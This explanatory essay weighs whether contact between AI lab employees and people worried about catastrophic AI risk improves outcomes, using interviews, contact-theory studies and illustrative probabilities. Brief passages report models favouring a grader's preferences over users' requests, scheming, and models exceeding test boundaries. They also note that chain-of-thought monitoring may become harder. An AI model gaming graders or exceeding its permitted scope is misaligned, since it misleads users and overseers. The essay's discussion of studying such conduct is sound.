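# Does contact between AI lab employees and people worried about large-scale AI risk make good outcomes more likely?

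## The claim, the people and the forms of contact

A handful of companies, usually called frontier labs, train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some people around these labs, and a fair number inside them, think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe for society or for humanity as a whole. Constellation, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, names three versions of this large-scale risk: humans permanently lose control of their civilisation to AI systems, AI leads to mass deaths or extinction, or large authoritarian regimes become impossible to dislodge. Concerned people are those who treat such outcomes as a serious possibility and act on it, whether or not they work at a lab.

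Lab employees and concerned people often meet. They share offices and houses, write papers together and sometimes move from one group to the other. Contact means any channel through which they exchange information or views, from a friendship to a formal test of a model. Concerned people disagree among themselves about whether contact does any good.

### The claim

Put exactly, the claim is this: *contact between frontier lab employees and concerned people makes a good outcome from advanced AI, meaning one without a large-scale catastrophe, more likely than it would be without that contact.*

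This claim is weaker than it may sound, because someone can accept it and still think that contact is nowhere near enough. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, holds roughly this view. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he expects to do some good from inside the company, but writes that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) at a risk a prudent civilisation would accept.

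The claim doesn't require every form of contact to help. A weekly seminar could do good and owning a block of company shares could do harm, and the claim would still hold if the good were larger. The claim also doesn't imply that concerned people should take jobs at labs. Carlsmith discusses the view that people who want to slow or halt frontier development should work from outside, since the companies have strong incentives to resist. He doubts this view, but someone could hold it and still be glad that lab engineers have worried friends.

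Those who favour contact expect three benefits. The first is situational awareness, meaning that staff better understand what the models can do, what their company is doing and what may come next. The second is planning, because people who have talked through bad scenarios decide earlier what the company should do. They may write this into a frontier safety policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is a published set of rules on what safeguards a company will have before it trains or releases more dangerous models. The third is a culture in which staff react more seriously to troubling indicators, meaning test results or incidents that suggest a model is dangerous, deceptive or acting outside its permitted scope. A contributor to the online thread *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked...* bets that capabilities researchers, whose job is to make models more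 capable, would take safety concerns more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone worried about AI risk than if they talked only to each other.

The two main objections to contact are absorption and acceleration. Absorption happens when an organisation takes in its critics' people and language without changing course as they intended. The acceleration objection is that concerned people bring the labs talent and credibility, which make AI systems more capable sooner than they would otherwise have been.

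### Two groups that overlap

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the organised worry about advanced AI to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) some 25 years ago. Many of today's prominent researchers credit his writings with drawing them in. Concerned people have also worked inside the labs since the early 2010s, when some who wanted to build highly intelligent AI for humanity's benefit joined DeepMind, which offered more money and research time than universities could.

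Much of the money outside the labs comes from donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for tractable causes with large impact. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. By Transformer's count, it has put more than $205 million into groups working on the transition to advanced AI since January 2024. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism of this circle a little more credible.

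Carlsmith belongs to both groups. He spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how badly it might go. He puts the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and he thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that. He took a job there anyway, to help design the document that sets out the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. He thinks he is substantially more worried than the median Anthropic employee about AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend.

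Because the two groups overlap, a conversation between a lab employee and a concerned person may be between two concerned people who used to work together, which leaves less for it to change. If contact works by changing what people believe, most of its effect should come from conversations with staff who are not yet worried, or with concerned staff who lack a particular piece of information.

### Five forms of contact

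The forms of contact differ in who pays, what people may say and who can end the arrangement. These terms strongly affect which side influences the other.

**Friendship and shared housing.** Much of the field works and socialises in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find a safety researcher there without close friends, colleagues and lovers in the same office or in a frontier lab. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, once lived in a group house with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano. At the time, Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. No organisation funds this sort of contact, and no contract covers what friends may tell each other, apart from the confidentiality an employee owes the company. Either friend can end the contact, but would lose the friendship.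 Someone who would have to criticise a housemate's employer therefore has a reason to stay silent, even without pressure from the company. Transformer's sources mostly thought that people handle these ties in good faith, but the article raises concerns about groupthink and the appearance of conflicts of interest, which good faith doesn't remove.

**Shared offices and events.** Constellation is the main example. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, created it as a shared office where organisations concerned with the long-run future could exchange knowledge. Staff of MIRI and Open Philanthropy often worked there. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a $3 million grant for the space. By then people from roughly 20 organisations were using it, including Open Philanthropy's own staff. Two more grants totalling $16.75 million followed a year later, according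 to Good Ventures' *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses*. The centre is now a project of an independent nonprofit, Constellation Institute. It fills four floors of a building in downtown Berkeley, according to Constellation's job advertisement *Site Operations Lead*, and Constellation reports more than 300 visitors a week.

Constellation offers lab employees several forms of contact. Its *Visiting Fellowship* takes people who work full-time on AI safety, including at AI companies, for three to six months, with a limit of six months in any two years. Fellows get housing in Berkeley, travel and weekday meals but no stipend, and they keep doing their own work. No activities are compulsory, and fellows mix mostly over lunch and dinner. Constellation's *Network & Research* also lists weekly seminars and a day of talks for industry professionals in November 2025. It quotes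 Sam Marks of Anthropic, who calls his conversations there "an essential part" of how he formed his views on AI threats and research priorities. Constellation picks its own testimonials, so this one is weak evidence about the typical visitor, but in it a lab employee describes the effect the claim predicts.

A donor pays here, and some of the money houses and feeds employees of very rich companies. That is an odd use of charity unless the donor believes something close to the claim. The employer still decides what a lab employee may say over lunch. Constellation can refuse someone a place, the donor can stop giving, and a host can stop believing in the idea, as did the team that ran the Lightcone offices, another shared workspace in Berkeley, which it closed in 2023.

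**Joint research and fellowships.** OpenAI has scheduled a safety fellowship for 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows will work with OpenAI mentors on subjects such as safety evaluation, the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse, either remotely or at a desk at Constellation beside other fellows. The Constellation team that supports this programme also supports Anthropic's fellowship and Constellation's own, Astra, so the building hosts fellows from lab programmes and from one that is independent of the labs. Astra pays fellows $8,400 a month and provides about $15,000 a month in computing for each one who runs experiments.

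A lab that runs its own programme chooses the priorities and decides whether there will be another intake. It can also limit what gets published, though this is less visible. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts before release. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, and staff avoided projects they did not expect to be approved. An outsider who writes a paper with an OpenAI mentor presumably faces the same review, at least for the mentor's share of the work.

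**Formal evaluation or advice.** METR is a nonprofit, funded mainly by donations, that people in the field set up to evaluate frontier models. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after working at OpenAI. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and that other staff came from funding and recruiting organisations close to effective altruism. METR therefore has people who know how a lab works, but its assessors may be judging former colleagues. Because the lab owns the model, its agreement with the evaluator determines what the evaluator can see and publish. Either side can end the arrangement, but only the lab can cut off access. A stronger version of this arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a lab with continuing access to its models, staff and records.

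**Hiring.** The lab pays the people it hires, usually in salary and equity. Carlsmith describes his terms at Anthropic in unusual detail. He needs the company's sign-off for public writing about his work there. He can write freely on any other topic, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he informally tells the communications staff about AI-related pieces he is planning. He still expects informal pressure, and he grants that his salary and shares could bias his judgement. To guard against this, he keeps his finances in a state where he could comfortably leave and comfortably see the shares lose value. If he can't write roughly as much as he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. Carlsmith negotiated these terms for himself, and he already had a public reputation when he joined. The OpenAI employee's account suggests that a junior researcher elsewhere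 may get much less favourable terms.

### Why counting contacts does not settle the question

Counting lunches, fellowships and hires is not enough to show whether contact makes good outcomes more likely, because nobody observes the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the contact. Constellation reports that dozens of people from its past programmes have gone on to safety roles at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, METR and elsewhere. Even if all of them do excellent work, the count doesn't show what they would have done otherwise.

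The effect of contact is hard to estimate because the same people choose both the contact and their careers. The Visiting Fellowship in Berkeley admits only people who already work full-time on safety or something close to it, and many of them would probably have ended up in safety jobs without the fellowship. Similarly, a lab engineer who accepts an invitation to a safety seminar was probably a bit worried beforehand.

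Statisticians have a standard way to write this down. Take a lab's employees, and let $Y$ be 1 if an employee raises the alarm over a troubling indicator and 0 if not. Let $C$ be 1 for employees who have had contact with concerned people. Write $Y(1)$ for what an employee would do with contact and $Y(0)$ for what the same employee would do without it. Then

$$E[Y\mid C{=}1]-E[Y\mid C{=}0]=E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid C{=}1]+\big(E[Y(0)\mid C{=}1]-E[Y(0)\mid C{=}0]\big).$$

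The left side is the observed gap between employees with contact and those without. The first term on the right is the effect of contact on those who had it, and the bracket is the difference that would have existed anyway. As an invented example, if 60% of the employees with contact raise the alarm and 20% of the others do, contact appears to add 40 percentage points. But if 50% of the employees with contact would have raised the alarm anyway, contact added only 10 points, and the other 30 came from existing differences between the two groups.

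Even this picture is too optimistic, because employees influence each other. If an engineer repeats something heard at Constellation to a colleague who has never been there, the colleague is no longer a clean comparison. The outcome that matters is also what companies do, rather than what individuals believe. There are only a few frontier labs, and the best known have had concerned people around them for years, so there is no lab without such contact to use for comparison.

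Carlsmith imagines the current landscape with and without Anthropic, and feels worse about the version without it. But he adds that this comparison means little unless one also imagines what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might be doing useful safety work at a nonprofit, in government or at another lab, so a hire that looks like a gain at one company can be a loss elsewhere. The concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic is one of his reasons for thinking the company might do net harm.

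Single cases can be more informative than totals if someone can identify a particular decision, the people who made it and what they intended to do before the contact. Decisions that cost a company money are the most informative, since a lab would often have taken cheap precautions anyway. Carlsmith, who is worried about AI risk but very sympathetic to Anthropic, says he is wary of any story of impact that relies on the company acting at significant cost to its commercial success.

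## The argument for contact, step by step

A lunch between a lab engineer and a worried friend doesn't make AI any safer by itself. It matters only if someone at the lab later decides something differently because of it. Suppose a company has to decide whether to release a model after a test gave an ambiguous result. Contact improves that decision only if five things are true:

1. The concern reaches someone who is present when the company decides.
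2. That person comes to believe it.
3. That person speaks up.
4. The decision is open to change.
5. The change helps.

All five steps have to happen because of the contact, so an engineer who would have been just as worried without the lunch isn't evidence that contact helps.

### A worked example

Write $R$ for the concern reaching someone present, $B$ for belief, $S$ for speaking up, $O$ for a decision that is open to change and $H$ for a change that helps. The chance that contact improves a decision is then

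$$P(R)\,P(B\mid R)\,P(S\mid R,B)\,P(O\mid R,B,S)\,P(H\mid R,B,S,O).$$

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have gone well. Nobody has measured these probabilities at any lab, so the following values are purely illustrative. Suppose the concern reaches someone present at half of such decisions. That person comes to believe it 60% of the time, and a believer speaks up half the time. When someone does speak up, the decision is open to change in one case out of five, and four out of five changes help. Then

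$$0.5\times0.6\times0.5\times0.2\times0.8=0.024,$$

so contact improves 2.4% of such decisions. It changes 3% of them, and the remaining 0.6% change without any benefit or get worse.

Doubling the chance that a decision is open to change, from 20% to 40%, doubles the share of decisions that contact improves, to 4.8%. Doubling any other factor would do the same, but some can't rise much further. If everyone who heard the concern believed it, contact would still improve only 4% of decisions. If every decision were open to change, it would improve 12%. On these numbers, someone who wants contact to do more good has more reason to focus on whether the company can act on what its staff believe than on persuasion.

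Contact can also have side effects, and its critics fear acceleration most. Suppose a side effect does half as much harm as an improved decision does good, and let $q$ be its probability per decision. Contact breaks even when $q/2 = 0.024$, so a 4.8% chance of this harm cancels the whole benefit. Someone who thinks contact is obviously good has to believe either that the chain works much better than in this example or that the side effects are very rare or very mild.

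A lab makes many decisions, so a 2.4% chance of improving each one could still add up to a lot. Across 100 independent decisions, the chance that contact improves at least one is $1-0.976^{100}$, or about 91%. But whether a decision is open to change probably depends on things that stay the same between meetings, such as the company's finances and its rivals. In the extreme case, there is a 20% chance that the company is open to change at every meeting and an 80% chance that it never is. The average is still 2.4% per decision, but the chance of even one improvement in 100 decisions falls to about 20%. So two people could agree on every number in the chain and still disagree about contact if they disagree about whether labs refuse case by case or across the board.

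### Which people the concern has to reach

Thomas Larsen and John Wentworth, who both worked on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), disagreed about whom to talk to at a lab. Larsen and two co-authors had argued that more alignment researchers should try to buy time before dangerous AI arrives. *Ways to buy time* lists their ideas, including one-to-one conversations with AI researchers.

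Wentworth thought that general outreach of this kind skips the most important step, which is working out who has to make which decision and then contacting them. He put 80% of the value in that step. He compared it to selling software to hospitals, where a sensible seller finds out who decides on purchases at each hospital and goes to see that person instead of advertising to the whole industry. He also wanted to walk the decision-makers through the reasoning until they understood why a particular decision was right, since vague agreement that AI is dangerous wouldn't be enough.

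Targeting decision-makers could matter a lot, because someone who makes a decision alone doesn't have to speak up or persuade a group. In the worked example, if outreach is certain to reach such a person, and the person is free to act, contact improves $0.6\times0.8=48\%$ of their decisions. But they may not be free to act. Wentworth believes that as companies grow, incentives matter more than what individuals want, and that management can't control most of these incentives. This weakens his case for targeting decision-makers as well as Larsen's case for talking to everyone.

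Larsen replied that OpenAI had only about a hundred employees, as far as he knew, and that an ordinary engineer was only a few steps from the leadership. He thought good arguments would spread through the staff's existing conversations. Wentworth granted that if there were only a hundred people, one could simply talk to all of them. The labs are now too large for this argument to hold. In 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed a single open letter, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

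Reaching many people also helps because only one person at a meeting needs to speak up. In the worked example, there is a 15% chance that a given person hears the concern, believes it and speaks up. If three people at the meeting each have this chance independently, the chance that at least one speaks is about 39%, and contact improves about 6.2% of decisions instead of 2.4%. The real gain would be smaller because colleagues influence each other, so their chances of speaking aren't independent.

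Larsen favored general outreach mainly because he couldn't name the important decisions in advance. He expected them to arise inside the company, in circumstances outsiders wouldn't know about. The moderator of their discussion asked him for a concrete story in which an average employee's concern made a difference. Larsen imagined a junior employee who runs tests during training and notices that a system is rapidly becoming far more capable than people. The employee stops the run and shows the company's leadership a graph of the test results. The leadership warns DeepMind, and both companies stop scaling up and use their existing models to work on alignment.

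Wentworth was uneasy about a plan whose writers couldn't say who should do what, because they might be talking to the wrong people. He described a novice programmer who spends a week making a program 0.3% faster, when measuring which part was slow would have shown how to double its speed. Small improvements help, but the time spent on them could go to other work.

Wentworth seems right about the value of an hour of outreach, but Larsen's story suggests that a list of important people should include more than executives. The junior employee in the story matters because their job lets them see the result first and stop the run. A concerned outsider could identify the people with such jobs without knowing exactly which emergency those employees will face.

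### Whether people come to believe the concern

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates picked 92 of them from submissions to two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In each 40-to-60-minute interview, Gates presented arguments for worrying about advanced AI and discussed them with the researcher. Five to six months later, Gates contacted 86 of them again, and 82 replied. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports that 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

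If these shares refer to all 82 people who replied, about 42 reported a lasting effect and about 12 a new action. Even if the interview had no effect on anyone else, those would be about 43% and 12 to 13% of the original 97, so missing replies don't explain the result. A bigger problem is that Gates had no comparison group and relied on self-reports. A lasting effect on someone's beliefs could also mean they became more convinced that the worry is mistaken.

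Near the end of the interview, Gates also asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 said yes. The share would probably be lower for the whole group, since Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. Those who said yes were more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a rank correlation of 0.49), and nobody who said no reported a new action at work. Interest in alignment research predicted much less. None of the people who later reported a new action at work had said during the interview that they would like to work on alignment. An outsider who judges a conversation by whether the other person offers to switch fields could easily misjudge it.

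Expecting AGI (AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities) to arrive at all was nearly a precondition for worrying about it. People who join a company to build AGI presumably expect it to arrive, so in this respect they should be easier to convince than Gates's researchers, though they also have more to lose from being convinced.

As a student in Tübingen, Germany, Marius Hobbhahn had between 100 and 200 conversations about AI safety with academics, mostly PhD students. He reports in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* that most were more open to the concern than he had expected. But he writes that even people who think the problem is very big, and know they could contribute, "rarely change their actions". Many were keener to redescribe their current research as safety research than to change it. Hobbhahn finds this understandable, since a PhD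 student who leaves an established field may struggle to publish.

He was asking academics for a lot, though, since a new research direction can take years of work. Raising an objection at a lab meeting risks only some awkwardness and perhaps a promotion, so his experience may understate how often lab employees act on their beliefs.

The argument would be weaker if senior people were harder to convince, because they make more of the decisions. Hobbhahn found professors and postdocs the most dismissive, but he spoke to only a handful of professors. Gates found somewhat more sympathy for the arguments among researchers at higher-ranked universities. We can't infer much about executives from either result.

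The way people raise the concern also seems to matter. Hobbhahn got further by talking about technical problems, such as systems nobody can control or understand, than by talking about extinction, which made people take him less seriously. In *When would you leave Anthropic notes*, Lovkush recounts a friend's remark that working at a frontier lab is an evil act, even though the people doing it aren't evil. The friend agrees that calling people evil doesn't really change their minds.

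Weaker tests have produced much higher figures. Noah Wilson gave 100 people in the United States one text each, out of four about AI risk that took about three minutes to read, and 79% then said they were more concerned. He asked them immediately and didn't follow up later. He had no comparison group, because everyone read something worrying, and 20 of the 100 were friends and family.

Psychologists have studied a broader version of this question for decades, asking whether spending time with members of another group changes how people see them. In 1954 Gordon Allport proposed that contact reduces prejudice when the groups have equal status in the situation, share goals and cooperate, and when authorities, law or custom support the contact. Pettigrew and Tropp, in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006), combined 515 studies with about 250,000 participants and found that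 more contact was associated with less prejudice. The average correlation was modest, at about −0.21, which means contact accounts for about 4% of the variation in prejudice.

Allport's conditions helped but weren't essential. In programmes designed to meet them, the correlation was −0.29, compared with −0.20 elsewhere. Pettigrew and Tropp also checked whether the result arose because tolerant people seek out contact. When participants had no choice about contact, the correlation was −0.28, stronger than when they could choose freely, so self-selection didn't seem to explain the result.

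Later reviewers were much more doubtful. In *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* (2019), Paluck, Green and Green point out that 95% of those studies hadn't assigned contact at random. They found only 27 experiments that had done so and had measured the outcome at least a day later. In their view, it's still unclear whether contact works as a policy tool. One experiment they discuss put Christian and Muslim men in Nigeria into mixed or separate computer classes for 16 weeks. The mixed classes didn't reduce prejudice, but men in them discriminated less than men in the separate classes.

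*Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) covers only experiments whose researchers had publicly registered their plans in advance, which makes disappointing results harder to hide. Across 41 experiments with 39,623 participants, contact by itself improved attitudes and relations by 0.08 standard deviations, which is like raising the share of people who give a favourable answer from 50% to 54%. In-person programmes that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better. Contact affected how participants treated the people they had met more than it affected their view of the whole group.

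This research is a reason for caution about how much casual contact can achieve, but it applies only loosely to AI labs. It measures prejudice and relations between groups, not whether people accept an argument or change a company's policy. An engineer could grow fond of a worried colleague and still think the worry is silly. Affection can also make concerned people more forgiving of the labs. On the other hand, the typical programme in Lowe's review involved about an hour of contact, while friendships around the labs last for years.

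The Gates interviews are more relevant here because they concern the belief itself. Given these interviews, a 60% chance that a single conversation convinces someone that the concern is justified seems high. That figure could be about right for years of acquaintance, but no study has tested this.

### From belief to a changed decision

Someone can share the concern and still keep quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo considered this problem before he worked at OpenAI. He expected that some AI project would one day have to choose between deploying or enlarging a powerful system and holding back for more safety research. He thought most people discussing that choice would worry too little or know too little about the risk, so he proposed finding people who were already concerned and likely to take part in the discussion, and preparing them for it.

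Kokotajlo suggested that researchers draw up an official list of known safety problems and proposed solutions, so that someone in the meeting could check any claim of safety against it. They could also rewrite the main arguments to suit sceptical and impatient AI researchers. He recommended coaching for shy people and for those who come across as arrogant or paranoid, as well as rehearsals like the mock thesis defences he had seen in universities. He guessed that a month's delay won in such a conversation would add about 10% to the world's useful work on AI safety and policy.

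Preparing people to speak up looks like a low-effort way to get more out of existing contact. In the worked example, if preparation raised the chance of speaking up from 50% to 75%, contact would improve 3.6% of decisions instead of 2.4%. A summary of the proposal in an alignment newsletter raised a fair doubt about timing, suggesting that better estimates and explanations of the risks would help more at that point than rehearsals.

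Preparation won't help if the company can't or won't change course. Larsen was fairly hopeful that a lab would. He argued that if everybody at a lab knew that training too big a model would kill them all, each person would have a selfish reason to prevent it. That would take much firmer agreement than a general sense of unease. Wentworth replied with an example of how good intentions fail in a large organisation. One team writes a set of safety tests, and other teams then gain publicity, pay or promotion when their products pass. Those teams learn to build products that pass, even if everyone is vaguely aware of the risk. He thought a narrower request, such as not publishing advances in capabilities, was more likely to work because anyone can see when a company doesn't comply.

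Recent statements from the labs suggest that disbelief in the risk is no longer the main obstacle, at least among some senior people. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they can't safely slow the race on their own and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. The employees' letter also describes intense competitive pressure on each company and country. Executives may have other reasons to sound worried, so these statements don't prove that they are. If they are, however, more contact with them will add little until someone relieves that pressure. Staff might be able to change this if ignoring them would hurt the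 company.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo, Larsen and four co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, have since proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. They would slow research, force the labs to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. No single lab could do all this, even if all its staff agreed.

A contributor to the discussion *The AI people have been right a lot* argues that any organisation trying to make a reliable AI product would have strong reasons to measure rogue behaviour and build checks against it, even without an AI safety movement. If so, the 20% in the worked example may well be too high for decisions where safety and commercial interest diverge.

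### Whether the change would help

The argument so far has assumed that the concern is broadly right. Many AI researchers disagree. Maheen Shermohammed and Gates analyzed the 97 interviews and found that 22% of interviewees thought humanity would never develop AGI. The researchers were split on whether the main arguments for worry were valid. Some expected developers to solve alignment in the normal course of their work, and others thought testing would catch problems before release.

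Suppose such a sceptic puts the chance that a change helps at 8% instead of 80%. In the worked example, contact then improves 0.24% of decisions, and a side effect that does half as much harm as an improvement does good cancels the benefit if its chance is 0.48%. A concerned person can reply that a precaution may be worth taking even if the danger turns out not to exist. An extra week of testing is a burden on a company, but it could do far less harm than releasing a model that the company can't control. The disagreement is then about how large the risk is and how much of a burden the precaution would be. A sceptic who thinks the risk is small but not negligible might still support minor precautions and oppose long delays.

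Another objection is that, although AI can do serious harm, talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that are happening now, such as surveillance, fraud and discrimination. Most of the academics Hobbhahn spoke to found deliberate misuse, including state surveillance, much more plausible than unintended effects of a powerful system. That doesn't show that one worry displaces the other. But a safety team has limited time, and if contact persuades a manager to move staff from fraud to loss of control, someone who cares mainly about present harms will reasonably count that as a worse decision. The objection is much weaker against measures that help with both, such as better records of what AI agents do.

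Another objection to Kokotajlo's proposal was that outsiders were presuming to know a system better than the people who built it. Kokotajlo had imagined an AI developer in the meeting offering an "amateur" safety strategy. A commenter found this condescending, since building the system might make the developer a professional. The commenter also thought Kokotajlo had settled on his conclusion in advance. People had come to fear AI because of particular arguments, and the commenter asked why anyone should assume a new system was dangerous if those arguments didn't apply to it.

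Kokotajlo answered that making AI capable and making it safe are different specialities, and that someone can be excellent at one and poor at the other. He also pointed to past designs, such as AI systems that only answer questions, which people had thought would be safe until they found dangers in them. He concluded that a new design deserves scrutiny even when the standard worries don't seem to apply to it. The commenter knew of no standard source for this claim and wasn't fully satisfied.

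I think both have a point, depending on what the outsider claims. Years of work on safety can qualify someone to ask what happens if a test misses a dangerous ability, but the builders are far better placed to know how a particular unreleased model works. Concerned people are therefore more likely to improve a decision when they bring questions and known ways of failing than when they come with a conclusion already reached.

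Someone who is right about the danger may still respond to it in a harmful way. Wentworth's example was Elon Musk, who became convinced that AI could be catastrophic and then helped found OpenAI. Wentworth noted that many people think the harm from this may outweigh all the good done by efforts to spread the concern. The commenter on Kokotajlo's proposal made a similar point about delay. A developer with a lead over its rivals might need that lead to use a system carefully, and could waste it by waiting too early. Kokotajlo agreed that this was possible and said he had meant a month as an average over such cases.

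Concerned people also don't all give the same advice. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI safety experts and reports more opposition to the field's standard views than the interviewer had expected. A lab employee who asks two concerned people whether to delay a release may get different answers.

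## What each side can learn from the other

Two concerned people may also give different answers because neither knows what the lab has built. So far, the argument for contact has been about what worried outsiders can tell lab staff. Lab staff also need to inform the outsiders, who will otherwise give confident advice about a model the lab has already replaced. Contact improves situational awareness when each side knows something the other doesn't and is free to share it, but limits on what people can share cause most of the difficulty.

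### What insiders know first

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold a lot of private information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the risks of different harms are. They added that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of it with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

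Some of this information concerns models the public never sees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, to examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders who judge the state of AI by the products on sale will therefore be out of date, though it's hard to know by how much.

Insiders also know what their company plans to build next, and those plans can make outside research obsolete. One of the better ways to catch a misbehaving AI agent is to read its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. Someone at a nonprofit could spend a year improving this method while a lab prepares models whose reasoning people can't read. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* mentions a leak to the news site The Information about new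 OpenAI architectures that would be harder to monitor.

### What outsiders may know better

Outside evaluators often specialise in one kind of danger. They can think of new ways to probe a system and can measure some risks more precisely than the company's own staff, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Apollo Research, for example, studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists findings from its work with OpenAI. One is that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for as training by trial and reward goes on. A product team could easily miss this because the model's scores would look good.

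Outsiders sometimes notice an incident before the lab does. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two external testing partners had found cases in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test.

Staff at one lab also can't see another lab's internal work, but an evaluator may work with both. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR has investigated an incident at OpenAI and is now investigating one at Anthropic. If METR finds the same failure at both companies, neither can easily dismiss it as a quirk of its own test setup. Confidentiality may prevent METR from sharing the details, but it could still use what it learned at the first company to ask the second a better question.

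Employees can also misjudge how outsiders see their company. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson calls the company's many internal debates a good thing. But policymakers in Washington are frustrated when companies oppose a rule one month and support it another. A friend in government could tell an OpenAI researcher that the company's change of position, which the researcher may have worked hard for, has made some officials trust the company less.

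### Why staff may know little about their own company

All this assumes that every employee knows what the company knows. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagines a careless lab where only ten employees take seriously the risk that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. One commenter listed reasons why the ten might struggle to do even things that take few resources. One reason was that the company might stop information from flowing between its parts, which the commenter had heard already happened to some extent. A safety team in that position couldn't check risky projects itself and would have to find someone on each project to do it.

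Another commenter thought it was a mistake to see this as something a company actively does. They argued that information flows poorly by default in any fast-moving organisation of 1,000 or more people, and that a company has to work even to make the flow bad rather than terrible. They said they might be relying too much on their experience at Google, but were willing to bet that more staff at Anthropic and OpenAI would agree than disagree.

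Arithmetic supports the second commenter. If an employee can keep up with the work of 50 colleagues, that covers about half the staff in a company of 100, the size Larsen had in mind for OpenAI, but only 2.5% in a company of 2,000. News can still pass between colleagues in the larger company, but it takes longer and loses detail. So an engineer who assures a friend that the company has a problem under control may be describing only one team's work.

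If information flows badly within a company because everyone is busy, an outsider who regularly has lunch with people from three teams may notice a connection that the teams have missed, and the company should be glad to hear of it. If the leadership restricts information on purpose, the same lunches look like a leak. The first commenter also imagined an extreme case, in which AI automates so much of the work that a small trusted group can build the most powerful system in secret. Most employees would then know little more about that system than their friends outside, who would learn almost nothing about it from talking to them.

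### What employees may tell outsiders

A confidentiality agreement stops employees from sharing facts that the company keeps private, while a non-disparagement agreement stops them from criticising the company, even if they use only public information. OpenAI's standard exit papers contained a non-disparagement clause until May 2024, when the company dropped it after a public controversy. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024), OpenAI told CNBC that it was releasing former employees from the clause unless it also bound the company. OpenAI apologised for not changing the wording sooner and said it had never taken back shares that people had already earned, even if they refused to sign.

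Still, a departing employee couldn't have been sure of that in advance. People who have just left a lab are among the most useful contacts an outsider can have, because they know a lot and no longer depend on the company for a salary. A clause that made them worry about their shares discouraged them from talking.

The signatories of the Right to Warn letter, published a few weeks later, wanted the companies to go further. They asked for four commitments:

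1. No agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and no financial retaliation for it.
2. An anonymous way to bring concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. Freedom to raise concerns with the same bodies and the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

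The signatories accepted that once a proper anonymous channel existed, staff should use it before going public. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, who had left. All four who still worked there signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee to sign by name. This is some evidence for the letter's claim that employees feared retaliation.

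The letter also criticised whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, because many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet regulated. California has since closed part of this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. They may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to a superior, even if the company has broken no law. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. But an engineer who takes the same concern to a friend, or to a researcher at METR, can't rely on these protections.

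Lab employees can share opinions much more freely than facts. Curi describes largely permissive policies that let researchers criticise rivals and discuss the AI race on X, partly because the companies need to keep them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a post by Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, who was unhappy with much of what the company did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI fired him soon afterwards in a dispute over information.

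### Two disputes over shared information

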